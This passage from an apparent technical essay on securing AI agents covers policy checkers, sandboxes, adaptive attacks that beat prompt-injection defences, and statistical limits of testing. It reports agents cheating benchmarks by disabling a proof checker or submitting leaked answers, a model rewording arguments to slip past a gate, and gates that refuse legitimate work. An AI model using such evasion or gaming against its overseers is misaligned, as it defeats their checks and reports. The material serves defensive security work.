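The guarantee that a forbidden action never runs depends on complete mediation, meaning that the monitor checks every action, and on an accurate record. An extra arrow in the record can cause a needless refusal, and a missing one can hide a leak. FORGE hooks into agent frameworks and common web libraries, so code that opens a network connection directly can bypass it. Palumbo and colleagues also exclude policies that let the agent alter the monitor's process. An agent that runs arbitrary programs therefore needs a sandbox as well.

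They compared two policies on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel and office tasks, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. They tested each setting five times, with 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked runs each time. In the results below, the harness also used a simple defence built into the benchmark, which repeats the user's request after each batch of tool outputs.

| Added protection | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
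|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| A model selects the permitted tools in advance | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FORGE with the FIDES information-flow policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| FORGE with its own provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

The FIDES policy forbids consequential actions once the agent's context contains untrusted text. The provenance policy instead examines each action and its arguments to check whether the user asked for that effect and whether the destination came from an acceptable source. An agent can therefore pay a bill at its user's request even after reading a web page. Agents completed nearly twice as many tasks under the provenance policy as under the FIDES policy, with about the same security.

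The benchmark counts some of the remaining attacks as successful even though FORGE blocked them. Excluding these lowers the attack success rate to 0.3% for the FIDES policy and 0.2% for the provenance policy. The rest are attacks on the agent's final written answer, which the monitor didn't check.

The comparison may be unfair to FIDES, since Palumbo and colleagues ran its policy inside FORGE, and FIDES has a planner that can hide tool results selectively. The test also used GPT-4o, an old model, and attacks that came with the benchmark. An attacker who had read the policy might do better.

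Enforcement can also help an agent do its work. In a simulation of airline customer service, FORGE raised the average success rate of three newer models from 74.7% to 81.5%, although one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, did slightly worse. When an action was refused, the agent received an explanation and could correct its mistake.

### What AGATE and PerMIT still trust

AGATE tracks data with less overhead, by comparing what an agent sends with what it has read. In one of its test cases, an agent receives maintenance instructions to copy a "deployment check" value, actually a server credential, from a local file into a public internet record. Each step looks routine, but a match between the outgoing text and the file can show where the value came from and reveal the transfer.

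Because AGATE matches short pieces of text, a message that copies nothing gets no label, which avoids the explosion. However, a model can get past the matching by rewording. In one test, the gate refused a request to delete mail permanently because the arguments matched untrusted text. The model rewrote the arguments, and its next request reached the deletion tool, which was a harmless dummy. FORGE's arrows don't depend on wording, so this rewriting would not remove them. AGATE's gate can also block legitimate work that copies text. It refused something in 6 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios, and 5 of the 8 refusals were for legitimate reuse.

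PerMIT protects an agent's long-term memory, where a planted instruction can stay inactive for weeks. The planner receives stored outside content only as an opaque handle, which it can pass on without seeing the content. A quarantined reader without tools searches the memory. A value can reach a sensitive tool only if the user typed it or someone confirmed that exact value for that tool.

Jiang and colleagues proved this property and checked the proof of the single-user case in Lean 4, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The proof is about a mathematical model of the memory interface, so it applies to the running code only if the code matches the model.

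| | AGATE | PerMIT |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what decides | Fixed checks and, where the operator allows it, a person's approval | A person, a language model or both, at the gate |
| What must work correctly | The gate, its connections to each harness, the operator's settings, the stored approvals and records, and the host's interception and access controls | The memory interface, its labels, the protection of stored content from alteration, the display of the exact value, and the decision at the gate |
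| What an approval covers | One session and exact arguments, for a limited time and number of uses | An exact value for one tool, with no limit on time or purpose |

AGATE's list depends on the harness. On one of the three harnesses that Zhang and colleagues tested, the gate could record a forbidden action but not stop it, so it wasn't a reference monitor there.

With PerMIT, the person or model that makes decisions at the gate is part of the trusted computing base (TCB). When the gate accepted everything, up to 10% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. None succeeded when language models made the decisions. That is encouraging, but Jiang and colleagues haven't tested attackers who search for text that fools those models. Approvals are also broad, so a user who approves an accountant's address for the email tool has also approved it for later emails sent for different reasons.

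### Hosts, hypervisors and encrypted memory

A policy checker is a program, so an attacker who controls the computer it runs on also controls the checker. Zhang is unusually frank about this, and lists the Python interpreter, the storage system, the host's operating system and the person who approves requests among the parts that Agent libOS has to trust. If the company turns on the graphical interface, it must also trust that interface and all the software it is built from. Zhang doesn't claim that the design is as strong as an operating system's own sandbox.

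The choice of sandbox determines what else the company trusts. A container, the lightest common kind, shares the host's kernel, so a flaw anywhere in the kernel may let the agent escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel and relies on a hypervisor, the software that divides one computer into several. The hypervisor usually gives an attacker less to attack, though the tester Schneier quoted found off-the-shelf virtual machines inadequate for agents with hacking skills.

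If the company rents its computers, it also depends on the cloud provider, whose hypervisor can normally read a customer's memory. Confidential computing takes the hypervisor out of the TCB for secrecy. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys the hypervisor can't obtain, and signs a statement of which software it has loaded. The company's key server checks this statement, a step called attestation, before releasing any credentials. The processor, its firmware and the manufacturer's signing keys take the hypervisor's place in the TCB.

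Encrypted memory does not protect against the software running inside it. A misled agent can leak source code from it as easily as from ordinary memory, because the processor decrypts the code for the agent to read. Encryption also does not stop the provider from switching the machine off.

The manufacturers also excluded attackers who physically tamper with the memory hardware. In 2025, researchers defeated the protection by attaching devices between server processors and their memory. In some cases they obtained keys used for attestation, which would let an attacker forge the signed statement. The people best placed to attach such a device work in the provider's data centre, and many customers buy confidential computing so that they need not trust the provider. For those customers, the exclusion removes much of what they thought they were paying for. It matters far less to a company that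 runs its own locked server room.

### Lost tasks, tired users and wrong rules

A strict policy makes an agent much less useful. In the AgentDojo test, FORGE's provenance policy prevented the agent from completing about a quarter of the ordinary tasks it could otherwise complete, and the FIDES policy about 60%. Whether this loss is acceptable depends on the assets. A company might accept it for an agent that moves money but not for one that sorts public documents. The loss can also weaken security, since people who can't get their work done through the protected agent may use an unprotected one.

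Many designs recover some of the lost tasks by asking a person to approve them. Meta warns that a system can satisfy the Rule of Two and still fail because a user blindly confirms a warning. Suppose an agent makes 40 requests for approval a day and one in 2,000 is an attack. The user sees an attack about once every 50 days and otherwise learns that the right answer is "yes". Clearer warnings do little to reduce this approval fatigue if they are just as frequent.

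To ask users for approval less often, a system must make each approval cover more. AGATE's approvals expire quickly, which limits the damage from a mistake but means users are asked more often. PerMIT's approvals last, and in its shared version, once enough users have approved an item, other users don't need to confirm it. In a simulation of 120 users, this reduced the number of approvals per user by an average of 2.36, or 38%.

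Users who skip the question then depend on other people's judgement. Jiang and colleagues calculate that, with the reviewer accuracy they assumed, a poisoned item has at most a 0.9% chance of becoming trusted in each attempt. At that maximum rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once, so it is very important to limit how many identities an attacker can obtain. The risk also rises if reviewers make the same mistakes, as copies of one model may well do. Long-lived approvals therefore make sense for low-value actions, and expiring ones for payments and credentials.

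A policy can also misstate what the user wants. This risk is greater with an agent than with an ordinary phone app. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs, but an agent's task changes with the conversation. If an agent's rules are too broad, the checks have few grounds to refuse a request. AGATE's authorisation check refused 5 requests across a set of attack scenarios when Zhang and colleagues declared 22 tools permitted in advance, and 11 when they declared none.

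Palumbo and colleagues use a language model to translate written instructions into Datalog, but they don't trust the translation. They check that some rule covers each instruction and that some instruction justifies each rule. They also finalize the policy before the agent starts, so the translating model plays no part in enforcing it, but the policy can't adapt to an unforeseen task.

A rule can look correct at first and still fail to enforce what was intended. A company might tell its coding agent to run a security scan before publishing any code. If the formal rule requires only that a scan has been run, the agent can scan the code, change it and publish the changed version without scanning it again. In their test with Microsoft's Copilot coding assistant, Palumbo and colleagues required the scan to come after the latest edits and to cover them.

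## Testing the system against the adversary it assumes

A team can be wrong about its rules, its sandbox or its list of trusted parts without knowing it, so somebody has to attack the system before a real adversary does. The testers should have the same knowledge and resources as the adversary in the threat model. If that adversary has read the checker's rules and can make 10,000 attempts, the testers need to read the rules and make 10,000 attempts too. Otherwise they may pass a system that doesn't meet its own threat model. Extra access, such as the company's credentials, may let them break the system without finding anything wrong with it.

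The testers also need an exact definition of a successful attack. For the first clause of the coding agent's policy, an attack succeeds only if private code or a credential leaves the company.

### Thirteen more defences, two years later

Research on protecting image classifiers showed how easily a weak test can make a defence look stronger than it is. The adversary in this research makes tiny changes to a picture, usually by following the gradient, so that the classifier mislabels it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, all presented as able to withstand a white-box attacker.

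Seven of the defences made the gradient useless to an attacker, for example by adding a processing step that has no gradient or by changing the picture at random. This stopped the standard attacks, but the pictures that fooled the classifier still existed. Athalye and colleagues made the gradient usable again by replacing the step that had no gradient with a smooth approximation, or by averaging over the randomness. They broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly, within the limits each paper had set for its attacker.

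They also listed signs that the test attack is at fault, such as a black-box attack doing better than a white-box one, or an attacker failing despite being allowed to change the picture without limit. A team testing an AI agent can make a similar check by first running the attack with the defence switched off. If the attack fails even then, its failure against the defended system is very little evidence that the defence works.

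Researchers responded to the criticism by testing their defences with adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences their designers had tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then picked thirteen recent defences and got past all of them.

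Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences whose designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without working out how to adapt it to their own. The attacks that succeeded were simpler than those in the original papers and used only well-known tools. But no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences, so Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks.

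### Twelve defences for language models

The same thing happened with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025; published at USENIX Security 2026) attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations.

"The Attacker Moves Second" describes tests with four kinds of attacker. The first uses the model's gradients. The second is a language model trained with rewards for successful attacks. The third keeps a pool of earlier attempts and has a language model vary the most promising ones. The fourth is a group of more than 500 people who competed for $20,000 in prizes. All four repeatedly try an attack, see how close it came to succeeding and revise it.

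| Type of defence | Defences | Success of fixed or weaker attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markings in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | As low as 1% for the first two | Over 95% for the first two, 96–98% for RPO |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 2% for MetaSecAlign | 100%, every case tested, and 96% |
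| A separate detector | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | 0–28% with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71% for PIGuard, 90–94% for the others |
| A check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Near zero for Data Sentinel | Every case for Data Sentinel, up to 95% for MELON |

MELON is a rare case in which the effect of keeping a defence's design secret has been measured. It runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, they probably came from an injected instruction. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about the second run. Once the attacker had the paper and the code, it found text that made the agent behave differently in the two runs, and its success rate rose to 95%. Secrecy had therefore stopped about a fifth of the attacks.

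GPT-5 Mini was the most resistant model, and the benchmark's fixed attack never succeeded against it, with or without a defence. The search attack succeeded in 75% of cases against the undefended model and in 47–81% with one of the defences in place. Successful searches against any of the models typically took 13 to 110 queries.

People were still better attackers than the search. On the 29 scenarios that both tried, the participants together broke all 29 and the search broke 69%. The several hundred participants had far more tries than the search, but the best individual who attempted all 29 also did slightly better than it, breaking 75%.

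The table shouldn't be read as a ranking of the defences, because Nasr and colleagues tested each one on benchmarks that suited it and chose whichever attack they expected to work. The attacker also had plenty of computing power and, in the detector tests, could see the detector's confidence score, which a real product might hide. The models date from 2025 or earlier. The original claims still fail despite these limits, because they were about attackers in general.

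The study also left out CaMeL and similar designs, which plan before reading untrusted text, because the attack would certainly have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. The twelve defences that failed all depended on a model recognising or resisting an attack.

### What changes when the attacker may revise

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark listed by ICML 2026, measured how much an attacker gains from revising its attacks. Three models attacked and defended in every pairing across 21 scenarios, such as a coding assistant that holds another user's password. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and remembered all of them, while the defender started each round with no memory of earlier ones.

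| Defending model | Attacks that succeeded in the first round | Attacks that succeeded within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The abstract on the ICML site gives slightly higher figures, 8.3–19.0%, for 15 rounds. Success was still rising in the last round, so the figures are weak evidence about round 100.

More attempts would raise the success rate even if the attacker learned nothing, so Jain and colleagues ran a control on three scenarios. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 battles, while attackers with the same 15 attempts but no memory of them won none. Nearly all of the gain on these scenarios therefore came from learning.

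The choice of test attacker also mattered. Across all three defenders, Opus won 16.8% of its battles as the attacker and GPT-5.4 won only 5.4%, so a company that tested with GPT-5.4 alone would have measured about a third of the risk it would have found with Opus. Models may also refuse to write some attacks, and a refusal looks the same in the results as a successful defence.

Averages hid large differences between scenarios. In a larger follow-up, Opus gave away the password in 30 of 60 battles and Gemini in 3. When the attacker forged a reviewer's authority to get a paper accepted, Gemini gave in 26 times out of 60 and Opus never did. A company should look at the scenario closest to its own system before considering the overall score.

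The number of successes also depended on how success was defined. The main scoring counted 108 successes in 945 battles, while a broader check that scanned everything the defender wrote counted 152. Some of the extra cases only repeated text the attacker had supplied. The defenders had no real tools, so the benchmark measures what models write and doesn't test whether a policy checker would have stopped them.

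### What a clean test proves

Suppose a team attacks its system 300 times and every attack fails. This doesn't show that *p*, the chance of success per attempt, is zero. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time comes from

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

With 300 trials, the team can say with 95% confidence that *p* is no higher than about 1%. Whether that is low enough depends on how many attempts the adversary gets. If *p* were 1%, an adversary with 100 attempts would probably succeed at least once.

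The team can also work backwards from the risk it will accept. Suppose the threat model concedes 17,600 attempts, as many as there were agent actions in the Hugging Face attack. To keep the total risk under 5%, *p* must be below about 0.0003%:

1 − (1 − p)¹⁷⁶⁰⁰ ≤ 0.05, which gives p ≤ 2.9 × 10⁻⁶

By the 3/*n* rule, showing this takes about 1.03 million clean trials. For a 5% risk at 95% confidence, the team always needs about 58 clean trials for each attempt it assumes the adversary will get, so its 300 trials are enough for an adversary who gets five attempts. At 10 cents each, the million trials would cost about $103,000, and the attacker's 17,600 attempts would cost $1,760.

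Even a million trials would prove less than this if the real attacker learns, because *p* depends on the attacks in the test as well as on the system. In Jain and colleagues' control, attackers without memory won none of 36 battles, which limits their chance of success per battle to about 8%, or 9.64% by the more cautious formula the researchers used. That limit was correct for attackers without memory but didn't apply to attackers with memory, who won 36% of their battles.

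A better trial is a whole campaign, in which a fresh attacker makes all 17,600 attempts and learns as it goes. If 59 such campaigns all fail, the team has 95% confidence that the next one has less than a 5% chance of success. This again takes about a million attempts, but now only the campaigns have to be independent of one another. The result still holds only if the real attacker is no better than the test attackers and the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. A team can't take the second condition for granted with a model that may recognise a test.

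A proof or a structural check is stronger evidence than a test against sample attacks because it doesn't depend on which attacks were tried. For example, an engineer can confirm that a sandbox has no route to the internet by reading its settings and trying to connect, without guessing how clever the attacker will be.

A guarantee holds only under the assumptions of its proof. Some image classifiers come with a certificate that no change to an image below a stated size will alter the answer. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, describes an attack that broke defences of this kind. A change can exceed the certified size and still be hard for a person to notice, so an altered image can fool the classifier even when the certificate is correct. For an agent, the usual gap is that one person proves the rules correct and another configures the network,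 which may not match what the proof assumes.

### Attacking the partition

The coding agent's team has already assumed that an attacker will mislead the model, so the team can skip that step and test whether the other parts of the system withstand the attack.

The most direct way to test the system is to replace the model with a test program. The harness handles the program's tool calls just as it would the model's, so testers can send any call they like without having to persuade a model to make it. They plant a fake secret in the private code and monitor every route by which data can leave the system. An hour of this may test the checker harder than weeks of prompt injection, and the result also covers a model that misbehaves on its own.

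The team then does the same with the other untrusted parts. It installs a hostile package in the sandbox, and finally runs that package and the hostile model together and lets them exchange information. It should also replace a trusted part, such as the package proxy as first built, with a hostile version. This time the fake secret ought to get out. If it doesn't, either the team didn't need to trust the proxy or the leak alarm doesn't work.

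In a second group of tests, the testers look for ways around the policy checker. They list every protected resource and every route to it, then try each route without going through the checker. For the coding agent, the routes include direct network connections, the package proxy, shared caches, logs, error reports, public replies and any helper program the agent can start. The testers also crash the checker during a request, or make it respond too slowly, and confirm that the harness refuses the request.

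Ordinary tasks belong in the test too, because a checker that refuses everything would pass all of these attacks.

The team should repeat the whole set of tests whenever someone changes a connection, a permission, a tool, a rule or a library that a trusted part uses. Most of the tests are ordinary programs, so they can run automatically. Replacing the model shouldn't affect the results, since the tests don't rely on it. But the team needs to retest a guard model on a schedule because of the unannounced updates that Rando and colleagues describe.

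### When the tested agent is the adversary

A benchmark for AI agents needs a trust boundary, because the agent must not reach the answers or the scoring program. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) treats the agent under test as the adversary. The trusted computing base consists of the host machine, its isolation software and BenchShield's checking components. The agent, its workspace and most of the code supplied with the task are untrusted.

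In two reported cases, an agent got full marks dishonestly even though the scoring program ran in a separate environment. One agent had to prove a theorem, and it submitted a file that switched off part of the proof checker. The file went through the one opening that the designers had deliberately left. The other agent had to match customer records, but it found the hidden answers in a public repository and submitted those. Its file looked exactly like honest work and didn't breach any boundary around the scoring program.

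Zheng and colleagues examined 456 runs in detail and found cheating of this kind in 69%. They had selected those runs from more than 31,000, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often agents cheat. The timing is more useful to testers, because it shows that a short trial could easily miss the cheating. In a typical case, the agent first tried to cheat 60% of the way through the run, after a good deal of honest work.

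BenchShield was tested on replays of cheating agents' recorded actions, which are a hostile replacement of the kind described above. In 60 replays, it never certified the run as clean. It identified 50 as violations, gave no verdict on 8 and reported the other 2 only as runs of a vulnerable task. It also wrongly flagged 3 of the 84 honest runs. By the 3/*n* rule, zero false certificates in 60 replays gives an upper bound of about 5% on the rate of false certificates. The replays were also fixed attacks, made by agents that weren't trying to evade BenchShield, so an adaptive agent might do better.

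Zheng and colleagues also compared a formal model with real cases. In the model, moving the scoring program to a separate environment completely blocks three of their seven kinds of failure, including exposure of hidden information. In the recorded cases, the same measure removed between 82% and 95% of the vulnerable tasks for the kinds it mainly affects. The rest remained vulnerable partly because the model represents a submitted file as a single object, without its contents. Blocking outside network access removed only about 2%, since most of the cheating was local. No isolation measure helped when the scoring program counted a crash as a pass, or when it accepted work that met the tests but didn't do what the task was meant to achieve.

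### Reopening the threat model

A failed test obviously sends a team back to its threat model. Other events should do so even when all the tests pass:

- Someone gives the system a new tool, credential, data source or connection.
- An untrusted part starts doing a job that a policy clause depends on, as when a guard model gains the power to approve requests.
- The asset becomes more valuable, or the company makes a new promise about it.
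- A new model or a price cut lets the adversary make many more attempts for the same money.
- Researchers break a similar system, or publish an attack that the threat model excluded as impractical.
- An alarm goes off that nobody can fully explain, even if it did no damage.

An alarm can be a reason to investigate further even when its cause is known. OpenAI's first alarm, in June, was evidence against the company's assumption that test runs were separate.

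People can only notice that an assumption has failed if somebody wrote it down precisely. The coding agent's company might have written:

"The sandbox protects our source code against realistic attackers."

A more useful version, for the design with approved packages loaded in advance, would be:

"An attacker cannot send private code outside the company, even if they control the model and every package in the sandbox, have read the policy checker's rules and make 20,000 attempts a day. This claim depends on the sandbox host, the policy checker and the people who approve code changes and write public replies. It holds only while the package store has no outside connection. The platform team tests the claim after every network change and will review it by 1 March 2027."

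No test could contradict the first version, because nobody has said which attackers are realistic. If a developer reconnects the package store to the internet to fix a failing build, anyone who has read the second version can see that the source code is no longer protected.
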